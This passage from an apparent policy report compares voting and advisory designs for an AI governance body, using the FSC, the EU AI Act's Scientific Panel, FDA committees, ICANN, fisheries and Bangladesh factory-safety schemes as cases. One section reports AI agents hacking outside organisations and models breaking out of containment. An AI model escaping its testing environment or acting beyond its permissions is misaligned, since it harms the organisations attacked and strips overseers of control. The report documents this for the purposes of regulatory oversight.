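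Industry may have got what it wanted, but it did so by persuading the other chambers. The environmental chamber was the most enthusiastic of the three, perhaps because the bargain was good, since members passed a companion motion the next day to strengthen the remedy package. Resignations could also explain the enthusiasm. When an NGO resigns, the votes of the remaining members count for more, and those members are likely to be more willing to compromise with companies. A chamber's views can therefore shift while it keeps its full third of the votes.

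### How slowly the rules change

Critics also complain that the FSC's working groups take years, as with the policy on converted forests. According to GlobalSustain's *Updates on the Finalization of FSC Policy on Conversion* (2021), a working group had agreed on nearly everything by May 2021, including keeping the 1994 date, but could not agree on how companies should make up for past clearance. The FSC asked a consultant to set out options. Its board adopted a policy in August 2022 and the members voted in October, 17 months after the FSC had reported the impasse. The FSC itself described the decision as the result of many years of discussion, and FSC UK's *FSC General Assembly 2022* presents years of talks as sometimes necessary for agreement.

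The assembly as a whole is slow, but it does pass motions. FSC (2023) reported that 14 motions passed in Bali, and FSC's *Motions Outcome* lists 21 that did not pass in the 2021–22 assembly, so 40% passed. FSC reported that members voted on 36 motions at the latest assembly, in Panama in October 2025, and it named 16 that passed, or 44%. These rates don't measure importance, because a motion to adopt new terminology counts as much as one on fraud.

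Motions on three subjects failed in the 2021–22 assembly but passed in Panama: holding assemblies online, applying the FSC's landscape approach to a wider range of woodlands, and tracking timber volumes. Motions on auditors' skills and animal management also came back, but neither is on the FSC's list of those that passed. So a chamber's veto can delay a change by three years, until the next assembly, or longer.

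The delay also changed what members were voting on. Bali's motion 30 called for system-wide volume tracking. Panama's version asked for "a roadmap" towards it, with possible implementation by 2030 and a review at the next assembly in 2028, according to FSC's *Voices from the General Assembly* (2025). Mongabay's *FSC to vote on new traceability rules amid fraud allegations* (2025) reported that the British retailer Kingfisher proposed the new motion and the conservation group WWF seconded it. According to its text, the FSC's existing controls could not prevent false claims.

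The FSC's leadership supported volume tracking before the vote. In reply to its critics, the FSC called volume tracking a critical step and said its own digital platform could deliver it, but also said that reports of widespread false claims relied on outdated information. A system that most members wanted in 2022 may start eight years later, if at all, and the chamber rule caused at least the first three years of that delay.

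The chambers are also hard to change. Indigenous organisations now belong mostly to the social chamber, and one motion for Panama, listed in FSC's *Motions Outcomes*, would have given them their own. The motion is not on the list of those that passed, and the current statutes still provide for three chambers. A fourth would have cut each chamber's weight to a quarter and the smallest blocking minority from a sixth to an eighth. Adding chambers for researchers, users or affected communities to an AI charter would likewise reduce each chamber's weight and the smallest blocking minority.

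### What the market caused

The most detailed academic study of the FSC, Moog, Spicer and Boehm's *The Politics of Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives* (2015), puts much of the blame for its shortcomings on market forces and the gap in resources between NGOs and companies, rather than on its voting rules. The study found that over the FSC's first two decades, companies and NGOs had written new forestry standards together, but the FSC had neither transformed commercial forestry nor stopped tropical deforestation. NGOs then faced a dilemma about whether to stay, and each departure made the FSC look less legitimate. As a single case study, it can trace how things went wrong but can't show how the FSC would have fared under a different voting rule. It also uses a theory about how dominant groups keep their power, which inclines it towards explanations of that kind.

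Reform of how auditors are paid is a clearer test, because it stalled without any chamber vetoing it. Forestry companies choose and pay the certification bodies that inspect them, and critics say this rewards leniency. In 2017 all three chambers agreed to a motion to examine threats to the integrity of the system. A report for the FSC then acknowledged the problem and recommended more research. By Earthsight's account, the FSC told members in 2021 that the main obstacles to reform were a risk of poor uptake and higher certification costs, and left the matter unresolved. The FSC feared that companies would not buy a more expensive label.

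In a different defence, reported in Green Building Advisor's *Greenwashed timber*, Kim Carstensen, then the FSC's director general, said that the arrangement was no different from a corporation paying an accounting firm to audit its finances, and that the FSC acts on independent audits of the certifiers. The comparison is fair, but it is less reassuring as a defence because accounting has had its own scandals with clients who paid the auditor.

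Companies that dislike the FSC's rules can also move to a rival label. The largest, PEFC, started as a European scheme and grew by taking in national schemes from around the world. *Seeing the trees for the forest* (2022) analysed 20 years of adoption and found that FSC certification had stagnated worldwide while growing in some countries and declining in others. It considered governments and competing labels as explanations. The FSC's voting rule is the same everywhere, so it alone cannot explain these differences.

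NGOs have left FSC for mixed reasons. Earthsight's 2021 open letter, *FSC is no longer fit for purpose and must urgently reform*, says that Greenpeace International, Fern and other early supporters gave up their membership because industry had increasingly drowned out the environmental chamber. But when Fern, a European forest campaign group, left in 2011, its statement focused on the danger of giving FSC approval to carbon offsets, according to Eco-Business' *Ahead of meeting, Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) loses another supporter*. Fern was objecting to the offset policy rather than the voting rule, though a different rule might have changed the policy.

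Industry's veto and companies' freedom to leave the FSC also reinforce each other. If the economic chamber had had no veto in 2022 and volume tracking had become compulsory, some companies might have paid for it and others might have left. Removing the veto would therefore have achieved less than the voting figures suggest. Developers would find it harder to leave an AI body that controlled access to markets, so the voting rule would matter more there than it does at the FSC. The problem of who pays the evaluators would remain.

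### Chambers compared with a single pool

The chamber design protects a small group from being outvoted when another group adds members. Suppose an AI body starts with 100 members each from governments, developers and civil society, and counts all 300 votes in one pool with a two-thirds threshold. If 300 more developers join, developers hold 400 of the 600 votes, exactly two thirds, and can pass anything without the others. With chambers of equal, fixed weight, developers would still have a third of the weight after the 300 joined, and each developer would have a quarter of the influence it had before.

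Fixed weights cause trouble where a group has few members. An AI body might adopt the FSC's split between North and South because the South has so few laboratories. If three companies made up the Southern half of the developers' chamber, they would hold a sixth of the total weight and could stop any motion by voting together. The FSC uses UN or World Bank criteria to tell North from South, and on the UN's classification the leading Chinese developers would probably fill that half. The split might then give a veto to a handful of firms from one country. A small chamber is also the easiest to fill with friendly members, so control over admission is important.

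The main drawback of requiring every chamber to agree is that existing rules persist. In a simple model, a rule's strictness runs from 0 to 10, and developers want it at 3, governments at 6 and civil society at 9. Everyone in a chamber agrees, and each chamber votes for any change that brings the rule closer to its ideal. If every chamber must agree, a rule anywhere between 3 and 9 cannot change, because developers would reject any tightening and civil society would reject any loosening. If the groups instead vote in a single pool, each with a third of the votes, and two thirds is enough to pass a change, a rule at 5 moves to 6 because governments and civil society both prefer that. A rule at 8 also moves to 6, with the votes of governments and developers.

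Votes in a single pool tend to settle near the position of the middle group, while chambers that must each agree tend to keep whatever rule they inherit. The people who write the first standard would therefore have far more lasting influence in a body with chambers, and they might write it before civil society has chosen its representatives.

Real chambers are less rigid than the model. The economic chamber split 46 to 54 on volume tracking but agreed to a softer version three years later. Members can also trade one issue for another, as they did when they linked certification of converted forests with remedies for past harm. The model can't represent such deals because it uses a single number for strictness. The FSC makes bargaining easier by letting each chamber choose one motion to amend during the assembly week, if at least ten members of every chamber support the new text.

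A veto also protects reforms that members have already passed. The FSC's board and staff may not alter a decision of the assembly, so undoing one takes another vote in all three chambers. Industry can't drop the volume-tracking roadmap without such a vote, though it can argue about every step.

### When standing still favours release

Whether a frozen rule favours release or restriction depends on what the rule says and how the technology changes in the meantime. If the body has no standard for a new danger, developers are free to release unless the law requires approval first. They could then protect that freedom by voting against a new standard in their own chamber, however worried the other two chambers were. Where the law requires approval, deadlock helps the civil society chamber instead.

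A rule can also loosen without anybody amending it. As developers learn to get more capability from the same computation, the fixed limit on training runs in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would permit more dangerous systems every year. Governments and civil society could not lower the limit unless the developers' chamber agreed. Evaluation standards can weaken in the same way, because a test written for last year's models may miss what this year's can do. Timber grows slowly enough for an assembly to meet every three years, but AI evaluators would need to revise their tests several times between meetings.

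Some frozen rules would be too strict instead. If a required test turned out to be pointless, or a banned use safe, a civil society chamber could keep the restriction in place by withholding half its votes. That might harm patients waiting for a medical system. Still, evaluation rules left alone are more likely to become too weak than too strict, since the systems they cover keep getting more capable. Vetoes over revising those rules would therefore favour release on balance, which is the opposite of what many civil society groups expect when they ask for a veto.

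The FSC gives each chamber a fixed voting weight, which stops one group from swamping the others, and also requires a majority in each chamber, which lets half of one group block any decision. An AI body could use fixed weights for all its votes but require chamber majorities only for amending the charter, where making the rules hard to change protects the seats of the weakest members.

For evaluation standards, the body could require "more than two thirds" of the total weight instead of "at least two thirds". With three equal chambers, a chamber could then block a motion on its own only if it opposed it unanimously. The smallest blocking minority would rise from a sixth of the weight, which is half of one chamber, to a third. Both of the Bali motions that fell only in the economic chamber would have passed under this rule, with 74% and 69%. Civil society would have to stay almost completely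 united to block a weaker standard, which is a real drawback for such a mixed group. But developers could no longer keep an outdated test in place with half of their own chamber.

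## Advice that decision-makers must answer or act on

Weighted advice leaves the decision with others but obliges them to respond, for example by answering it, opening an investigation or getting a supermajority before refusing it. If the charter gives advice this legal effect, it can make someone examine a dangerous model that is already on sale, which a chamber's veto cannot do.

A binding civil society vote is hardest to defend in decisions about releasing AI systems. Weighted advice, which decision-makers must answer or act on, suits these decisions because states keep the final say and advisers take less of the blame than voting members would. Decision-makers may still find ways to avoid the advice.

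### Four legal effects

| Legal effect | What decision-makers must do | How they can still avoid the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish | Make the advice public | Ignore it and accept the embarrassment |
| Duty to reply | Explain in writing why they departed from it | Give thin reasons |
| Alert | Examine the matter and decide by a deadline whether to act | Look briefly and close the file |
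| Supermajority override | Follow the advice unless a large majority votes against it | Win the larger vote, or avoid asking for advice |

Publishing advice places the least burden on decision-makers, but it influences only those who care what outsiders think. A duty to reply also produces a written response that courts, journalists and rival governments can scrutinize. An alert gives the advisers some control over the agenda, which is often more useful than a good argument on a subject someone else chose. An override rule changes what happens if the decision-makers cannot agree.

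That last change is larger than it may seem. Suppose a council of 20 governments receives advice to suspend a model, and each government votes by coin toss, as in the earlier calculations.

| Rule | Support the advice needs | Chance that the advice prevails |
|---|---|---|
| The council must adopt the advice by simple majority | 11 votes in favour | 41.2% |
| The advice stands unless a simple majority rejects it | 10 members who do not reject it | 58.8% |
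| The advice stands unless 60% reject it | 9 members who do not reject it | 74.8% |
| The advice stands unless two thirds reject it | 7 members who do not reject it | 94.2% |

The first two rules differ only in the default, and that difference adds almost 18 percentage points. Under the last rule, an adviser with no vote needs only seven friendly or undecided governments to prevail. An override rule can also help the other side. At the International Seabed Authority, it favours approval of mining applications, as a later section explains.

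### How the EU's Scientific Panel raises an alert

The EU's AI Act contains the most developed alert procedure for advanced AI. It created a Scientific Panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission appointed 60 experts on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). They sit in a personal capacity, although some work for civil society organisations.

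The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 90* page. The law presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, but the Commission can also designate smaller models with equivalent capabilities or impact, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

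The detailed procedure comes from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025):

1. Panel members can start preparing an alert at any time, on their own initiative.
2. They write down the facts, their reasons and a contact point at the company.
3. At least a simple majority of the panel's members must approve the alert.
4. The panel sends it to the AI Office through a secure interface.
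5. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to take measures.
6. If it decides against measures, it closes the alert.

Step three requires a majority of all members, so an alert needs 31 of 60 votes however many take part. If ten experts are away, the supporters need 62% of those who remain. The panel's rules of procedure can allow voting by silence, under which members who do not object usually count as agreeing, and absences would then help an alert. The panel's secretariat proposes those rules and must agree to the version the panel adopts. The AI Office provides the secretariat jointly with the Commission's research centre, so the office that receives the alerts also helps to write the rules for sending them.

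In step five, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model itself, and request changes from the company, up to restricting the model or taking it off the market. But Article 90 provides only that the Commission "may" use these powers. The AI Office must make a decision about each alert, but it does not have to investigate.

The decision can also take longer than the two-week limit, because the AI Office can ask for more information before it decides, and the alert does not count as complete until that information arrives. The regulation sets no limit on how often the Office can ask.

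The panel can ask the Commission to request information from a company if at least a third of the panel's members (20 of 60) authorise the expert leading the task. If the AI Office refuses, it must give the panel reasons, and it must report regularly on how it has handled such requests to the AI Board, where the member states sit. The regulation imposes neither duty when the AI Office closes an alert. The panel could therefore receive less of an answer to a warning that a model endangers the public than to a request for a document. General EU law on giving reasons might fill this gap, but a charter should not rely on it.

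The regulation also leaves unclear whether alerts must be published. It requires the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where they would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests, but it does not mention alerts. Keeping an alert secret may sometimes be sensible, since publishing a flaw can help attackers. However, if the alert and the decision to close it both stay secret, nobody outside can tell whether the AI Office took the warning seriously. An AI body could instead delay publication for a fixed period.

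Secrecy affects the panel's own vote as well. When the Commission obtains documents from a company at the panel's request, only the lead expert and the two or so contributors on that task may see them. If an alert were based on those documents, at least 28 other members would have to vote for it relying on their colleagues' account of them. Civil society members would face the same difficulty when voting on classified tests, but the Commission chose these experts, and all of them have signed confidentiality declarations. Allowing a larger group, perhaps ten members, to read the documents would help.

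### No public alert so far

The Commission's rules on general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but its full powers to investigate began only in August 2026. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models in the meantime. But it did not appoint the panel until June 2026, so for ten of those twelve months there was no panel to raise alerts.

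The first serious test came in the autumn, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked outside organisations. The European Commission says it convened a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss models escaping control. It later sent both companies requests for information, and reported on 25 November, in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, that the panel had contributed questions. The companies had to list every case in which a model had broken out of containment, state whether the EU was affected, and describe what they had since changed.

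That account describes the panel's work since October and mentions no qualified alert. No alert had become public by early December 2026, though the panel may have issued a confidential one. It would be unfair to call this a failure, because the panel first met in person only on 23 November and the Commission was already investigating the most obvious case. An alert would therefore have added little, since alerts matter most when the Commission is reluctant to investigate.

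The incidents also exposed a problem that no voting rule can fix. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. If it does not, the AI Office might have no legal power to act on even a well-founded alert from the panel. An AI body's charter should therefore let advisers raise an alert about any model a developer is testing or running, including those not yet on sale.

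Drafters could also lower the threshold for an alert from a simple majority to a third of the members, the share the panel already needs for an information request. The Commission justified the simple majority by the possible implications of an alert for the company, which is a fair concern, since news of an alert could hurt sales or the share price before anyone had checked the facts. But an alert only opens a review, and missing a dangerous model would be much worse than using two weeks of officials' time. A third looks like a better threshold if the body keeps the alert confidential until the review ends.

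### The Advisory Forum

Most of the civil society organisations with a formal role under the AI Act sit in a different body, the Advisory Forum, which has 174 members from civil society, academia and industry. The European Commission describes the Forum's job as giving opinions, recommendations and written contributions when the Board or the Commission asks for them. The Forum cannot raise an alert, and the Commission has no deadline for responding to its advice. The Act does require the Commission to consult the Forum when preparing requests for technical standards, which is useful but weaker than a right to a reply.

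At the Forum's second meeting, on 16 November 2026, members elected two co-chairs, one for commercial and one for non-commercial views, and adopted their rules of procedure. The AI Office then presented possible subjects on which it wanted advice, and members discussed either AI companions or AI agents in small groups, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. For now, the AI Office both proposes most of the questions and receives the advice. Members also discussed the Forum's future work, so they may yet gain some influence over its agenda.

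Civil society groups with urgent concerns have raised them elsewhere, including in open letters, which nobody has to answer. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) described one from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three organisations that work on AI policy. The letter urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. It also called for the EU to check companies' claims about their models instead of relying on self-declarations.

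A simple link between the two bodies would improve on this. If a third of the Forum's members (58 of 174) signed a reasoned request, the Scientific Panel could be required to vote within a month on whether to send an alert. Civil society could then force a question onto the agenda, and experts with access to technical evidence would judge it. Industry members could use the same right against a competitor, so the request should have to name a specific risk.

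### How often the US drug regulator follows its advisers

The EU panel is too new to have a record. Drug regulation has a long one, and its decisions resemble those on releasing AI systems. In both cases, a company wants to sell a product, it has produced most of the test data itself, and people can die if the product is wrongly approved or wrongly rejected.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) convenes committees of outside experts, who hear from the company, the agency's reviewers and members of the public. The committees then usually vote in public on questions the agency has written, but the FDA makes the final decision. Most drug committees include a voting consumer representative and a non-voting industry representative.

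Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, of New York University and Yale, compared the votes of FDA advisory committees with the agency's later decisions. Of 759 committee meetings between 2008 and 2015, 404 involved a vote, and the researchers analysed 376 of them. The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society reported that the FDA departed from the committee's recommendation in 22% of those cases. The agency was more restrictive than the committee in 75% of the disagreements and less restrictive in 25%.

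Those totals combine new products with products already on sale, and the FDA treated the two very differently. Only 27 of the meetings concerned safety action, such as a new warning or a withdrawal. The FDA departed from the committee's vote in 13 of them (48%), and in 12 of those 13 it did less than the committee wanted, according to BioWorld. In the other 349 meetings, which concerned new products or new uses, the figures imply that the FDA was stricter than its advisers about 61 times and more lenient about nine times.

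The FDA tended to keep new drugs off the market longer than its advisers wanted and to leave existing drugs alone when its advisers wanted action. The researchers think this is because the FDA can ask a company for more data and wait for it, while a committee has to vote on the evidence it has that day. That is a good reason for caution about new drugs, but a weaker one for delay on drugs that patients are already taking, because waiting exposes more patients to the risk.

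The FDA was least likely to follow its advisers when they warned about a product already in use, and an AI regulator would probably do the same. Developers can release most models without anyone's approval, so most warnings would concern models already in use. This suggests that advice to restrict a system already on the market should have the strongest legal effect.

A later analysis, *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval and colleagues, 2023), found closer agreement. It covered 409 meetings on human drugs from 2010 to 2021 and found that 88% of the FDA's actions matched the committee's vote. The pattern of disagreement also differed, with the agency more often approving a drug after a negative vote than refusing one after a positive vote.

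The timing of the FDA's decisions probably explains much of the apparent conflict between the two studies. RAPS noted that many approvals after a negative vote came years later, when new evidence may have emerged. Because the FDA may approve a drug it first refused, a study that follows drugs for longer can find more agreement with positive votes and more disagreement with negative ones. Anyone who reports how often an AI body follows advice should state how long after the advice they checked.

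### What high agreement does and does not prove

An agreement rate of 78% or 88% doesn't by itself show that advisers strongly influence an agency, because both read the same data and would often reach the same conclusion separately. In a hypothetical case where a committee votes "yes" 70% of the time and the agency approves 75% of products without ever looking at the vote, they would still agree 60% of the time by chance (0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.25). The baseline for judging an agreement rate is therefore above zero.

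The better evidence of influence is that the FDA was less likely to go against a committee whose members agreed with each other. Fierce Biotech's *FDA goes against AdComm votes 22% of the time, study finds* reports this from a study of 2008 to 2015, in which no other factor the researchers tested made a difference. A united committee may be harder to defy, or the evidence may just be clearer when everyone agrees. Either way, a civil society panel that splits 9 to 8 should not expect its advice to have much influence.

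Decision-makers can override even near-unanimous advice. In June 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, although 10 of the 11 members of its advisory committee had voted against it. Several members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, who called it possibly the agency's worst approval decision he could remember, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee*. The FDA had used an accelerated route, which accepts evidence that a drug changes a biological marker likely to predict a benefit. The committee had voted on whether the drug's benefit to patients had been shown, and the FDA had not asked it about the accelerated route. Decision-makers who can change the question after the vote can avoid acting on the advice without formally contradicting it.

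Cases like Aduhelm, which the FDA approved despite a negative advisory committee vote, are rare. Citeline's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* reports that the consultancy 3D Communications counted only six such approvals from 2017 to 2022 and found that agreement between the FDA and its committees had risen since 2015.

But the FDA was also asking for advice much less often. It had sent 55% of the new drugs it approved in 2010 to a committee first, and 59% in 2011. The share was 8% in 2020 and 6% in 2021, according to Public Citizen, a US consumer advocacy group. Craven (2022) reported in *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* that Daval and colleagues, who produced those figures too, worried about the decline's effect on the credibility of approvals. In 2025 George Tidmarsh, then the head of the agency's drug centre, said he wanted to move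 away from committee votes on individual drugs altogether.

US law already required the FDA either to refer a new drug to an advisory committee before approving it or to summarize in writing why it had not. The agency's use of committees declined anyway. The duty to give reasons evidently did little to make the FDA seek advice, perhaps because a short standard explanation was enough to comply. This is the strongest argument in the FDA's record for letting advisers choose their own subjects, which the EU's Scientific Panel can do but its Advisory Forum cannot.

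### A patient's vote on drug safety in Europe

The European Medicines Agency gives patients a vote on its Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee, whose recommendations others can refuse. The committee began work in 2012 and reviews the safety of medicines already on sale. Member states appoint 27 of its roughly 35 voting members, and the European Commission appoints the rest, including one person to represent patients' organisations and one to represent health professionals. The committee tries to reach consensus and otherwise decides by an absolute majority of its members. The single patient vote rarely decides the outcome, but the patient representative sees the evidence and takes part in every discussion.

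The next step depends on how the EU authorised the medicine. For medicines with national authorisations, the recommendation goes to a group of officials from the national regulators. If the officials depart from it, they must attach a detailed explanation of their scientific grounds. Member states carry out the decision if it is unanimous, but the Commission makes the final ruling if the officials reach only a majority.

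The EU took more than four years to suspend hydroxyethyl starch infusions after its safety committee first recommended it. Doctors use the infusions to replace lost blood volume, but trials had linked them to kidney injury and death in some critically ill patients, and the EU restricted their use in 2013. In January 2018 the committee recommended suspending them because hospitals were still giving them to patients who should not have received them. Most national regulators agreed at first, but the Commission asked for more thought about patients who might need the product, and by the summer the regulators had settled for further restrictions and training. The committee recommended suspension again in February 2022, and the Commission ordered it in May.

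The second recommendation succeeded after four more years of use had shown that the restrictions were not working. The duty to give reasons did not prevent this delay, but it left a public record of why the regulators thought further restrictions would be enough, which made their mistake easier to see later. One case cannot give a rate of agreement to compare with the FDA's, but it fits the American pattern, in which regulators most resist advice to act against a product already in use.

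### Governments as advisers at ICANN

ICANN, the non-profit corporation that coordinates the internet's domain names, reverses the usual roles of governments and non-governmental groups. People from business, the technical community and civil society help to choose the board that makes the decisions, and governments advise the board through a Governmental Advisory Committee.

ICANN's bylaws have long required the board to tell governments when it does not follow their advice and to explain why. Since 2016, when the US government gave up its special oversight of ICANN, the board has also needed a vote of at least 60% of its members to reject advice given by full consensus, meaning that no government formally objects. After a rejection, the two sides must look for a solution both can accept.

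The board has 16 voting members, so the new 60% rule, which took long negotiation, raised the threshold from a simple majority of nine votes to ten. An earlier proposal for a two-thirds threshold would have required 11. One vote makes a noticeable difference on a divided board. If directors voted at random, the chance of enough votes to reject the advice would be 40% with a threshold of nine, 23% with ten and about 11% with 11. Because the threshold is a share of the whole board, abstentions also help the governments.

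In March 2011 the board approved .xxx, a domain for pornography, by nine votes to three with four abstentions, although several governments opposed it. Under the current 60% rule, nine votes would have been one short if the governments had agreed on an objection. They had not, so the rule would not have applied. Because the rule requires consensus, any one government can deny the others' advice its extra weight.

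Governments did reach consensus against the retailer Amazon's application for .amazon. Brazil and Peru objected to the company controlling a domain named after the region, and in 2013, after the United States chose not to object, the governments advised against the application. ICANN's rules for new domains already created a strong presumption in favour of following such advice, and the board rejected the application in 2014. Amazon challenged the decision, and in 2017 an independent review panel found that the board should have judged for itself whether there was a good public-policy reason for the refusal, instead of deferring to advice that included no such reason. The board let the application proceed in 2019.

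Two of ICANN's safeguards are worth copying. Advisers must now explain their advice, so the board and any later court can check it. And when the board acts on the governments' consensus advice, the governments cannot vote in the community procedure for challenging that action, which stops them from using the same power twice. An AI body that gave civil society council seats and also gave its advice formal weight would need a rule like the second.

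### Fishing quotas set above the advice

Fisheries provide a clear case of decision-makers ignoring good advice. Each year the EU's fisheries ministers set limits on how much of each fish stock their fleets may catch. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, an intergovernmental research body, gives them scientific advice on most stocks. *Landing the Blame* (Carpenter, Kleinjans and colleagues, 2016) compared the limits with the advice for 2001 to 2015. Ministers set about seven in ten limits above the recommended level, and in an average year the limits exceeded the advice by roughly 20% in total. Denmark and the United Kingdom received the most extra fish by weight, and Spain and Portugal received the most as a percentage.

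The advice was public, specific and expert, but that was not enough to make ministers follow it. Each minister had a fleet at home that would lose income at once if the catch limit fell, while the benefits of a recovering stock would come years later and be shared with other countries. The ministers also bargained in private, so nobody could easily see who had asked for what. Some of the excess was easier to justify, because boats that catch several species together may have to stop fishing altogether if the limit for one of them is close to zero.

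The same kind of advice has a much stronger effect in the United States. Under a 2006 act of Congress, the regional councils that manage fishing in federal waters cannot set an annual catch limit above the level their scientific committee recommends. Fishing interests have seats on those councils and can argue for a lower limit or divide the catch among themselves, but they can't vote to exceed the recommended level. The scientists, whom the councils appoint, can still come under pressure.

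### Why decision-makers follow some advice and not other advice

| Adviser | Sample and period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FDA committees (Zhang and colleagues) | 376 voting meetings, 2008–2015 | The FDA followed 78% |
| FDA committees, safety votes only | 27 meetings, 2008–2015 | The FDA followed 52% |
| FDA committees (Daval and colleagues) | 409 meetings, 2010–2021 | 88% of FDA actions matched the vote |
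| Scientists advising EU fisheries ministers | Annual catch limits, 2001–2015 | Ministers exceeded the advice in about 70% |

The comparison is rough, because a drug vote is usually "yes" or "no" while a catch limit can miss the advice by a single tonne, but the gap is too large for that difference to explain. FDA officials do not lose income when they follow a committee, and an unpopular approval may damage their reputation. Fisheries ministers who follow the advice face angry fishing towns. Decision-makers seem to follow advice when it protects them and resist it when it costs their own supporters money.

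An AI council made up of governments would fall between the two. Most governments have no leading developer and would lose little by following advice to suspend a model, though their businesses might depend on it. The United States and China would be in the position of the fisheries ministers. Requiring a 60% or two-thirds vote to reject advice would help when a few governments resist, because the others could let the advice stand. It would fail if the two large powers could persuade most of the council to vote with them, so the number of governments that depend on their chips or models matters as much as the percentage in the charter.

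Advice to restrict a model already in use should also carry more weight than advice to approve a new one. Advice to restrict could stand unless two thirds of the council rejected it within a fixed period, while the council would only have to reply to advice to approve. This arrangement favors restriction, as developers would object, but the FDA's record on safety votes suggests that regulators are already reluctant to restrict products once they are on the market. To limit the damage from bad advice, advisers could have to present evidence every few months to renew a restriction.

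The more force advice has, the more reason there is to lobby the advisers. Nobody has much reason to lobby the EU's Advisory Forum over a particular model, since its opinion would not oblige anyone to act. If the opinion could take a product off the market, developers would take a close interest in who sat on the Forum, who funded the members' employers and which of the developers' allies might apply for the next vacancy.

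## Binding civil society power over inspections

In 2013, clothing companies set up two safety schemes in Bangladesh that covered many of the same factories. One gave trade unions as many seats as companies on its governing committee and let them take companies to arbitration, while the other only asked workers' representatives for advice. Comparing the two schemes is the closest thing to an experiment on binding versus advisory power over inspections, though the comparison is messy.

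Both schemes responded to the collapse of Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka that housed several garment factories. *When industrial democracy meets corporate social responsibility* (Donaghey and Reinecke, 2017) reports that large cracks appeared in the building on 23 April. The bank and shops on the lower floors closed the next day, but several thousand garment workers went in, and the collapse killed more than 1,100 people. Auditors working to a voluntary industry standard had checked two of the factories shortly before the collapse.

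### The Accord

The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) was a five-year contract between trade unions and the clothing companies and retailers that bought from Bangladeshi factories. Two global union federations and eight Bangladeshi unions signed it, and the number of companies grew to more than 200. Four labour rights NGOs signed as witnesses, which gave them no vote, and the factory owners were not parties.

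A steering committee of three union members, three brand members and a neutral chair from the ILO ran the scheme. The committee aimed for consensus and otherwise decided by majority. If members voted with their own side, neither side could win without the chair. It is unclear from the contract whether the chair had a vote, or what happened to a dispute if the vote was tied, and a drafter should settle both points.

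The committee hired the chief inspector, who could not work for a company, union or factory, and approved the budget, but it did not vote on individual inspections. It could not interfere with the inspector's schedule or reports without clear evidence of malfeasance or incompetence. The inspector had two weeks to send each report to the factory, its workers' representatives and the brands, and no more than six weeks to publish it with any repair plan. Engineers made the technical judgements, while the unions helped to choose the chief inspector and could act if a brand ignored the findings. The same division of roles would suit AI evaluations.

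Each brand paid in proportion to the volume it bought from Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year. It had to make its suppliers accept inspections and carry out repairs, drop any that still refused after warnings, and agree on prices that made the repairs affordable. It also had to keep up its orders from its main suppliers for two years, as long as the business remained viable, so that it could not avoid the cost by moving to another country.

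### The Alliance

Some North American companies, led by Gap and Walmart, objected to the Accord's legal force and set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety in July 2013. Its board had four brand representatives, three outside experts, an independent chair and, until July 2015, the head of the Bangladeshi garment manufacturers' association. Business therefore held five of the nine seats at first. A labour committee advised the board. Only the membership fees were legally binding.

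Nine months after the launch, the Alliance's board accepted the labour committee's request for a rule against reprisals. But the rule protected only workers who faced an imminent and serious danger to life, whereas the Accord protected anyone who reasonably believed a building was unsafe. A factory that punished workers for raising safety concerns lost all its Accord customers, while the Alliance let each brand decide whether to keep buying from it.

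### What the inspectors found

Donaghey and Reinecke's figures, mostly from autumn 2016, do not flatter the Accord on every measure.

| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Factories covered | 1,646 | 770, about half of them shared with the Accord |
| Factories referred to a government panel as possibly life-threatening | 34 of 1,454 inspected (2.3%) | 26 of 662 inspected (3.9%) |
| Closures that followed | 16 | 8, of which 4 were shared |
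| Factories cut off from member brands | 41 | 97 |
| Use of the complaints system | 67 formal complaints, 24 of them from unions | 98,580 calls to a helpline |

Inspectors found serious problems in almost every factory. The company-led Alliance cut off about 13% of its factories and the Accord 2.5%, so the Alliance was more willing to punish suppliers. But cutting off a factory does not make it safer, and its owner may find buyers who check less carefully.

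The Alliance said in its final report that its factories had corrected 93% of the faults found and that 428 had finished all their repairs, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh* (2018). The Accord reported about 85% when its first term ended. Those rates are not comparable because the Alliance had removed 178 factories from its list for slow progress. If a scheme finds 1,000 faults and its factories correct 800, its repair rate is 80%. Dropping factories with 140 uncorrected faults and no corrected ones would raise that rate to 93% with no further repairs.

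Repair rates also count a locked fire exit the same as a weak column. In a student thesis written before the 2018 deadline, Hepburn found that about half of the structural problems in the Accord's data were still unfixed, many of them more than two years late. A critical report, summarised in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Retail group approves Bangladesh factories as safety concerns persist, report finds*, accused the Alliance of passing factories with vital repairs unfinished and of replacing deadlines in 2014 and 2015 with one in 2018. The Alliance called the report inaccurate and outdated. The AFL-CIO, the American union federation, supported the Accord, but one of its officials reasonably asked in International Business Times' *Bangladesh Garment Factories* who apart from the companies was checking the Alliance's reports.

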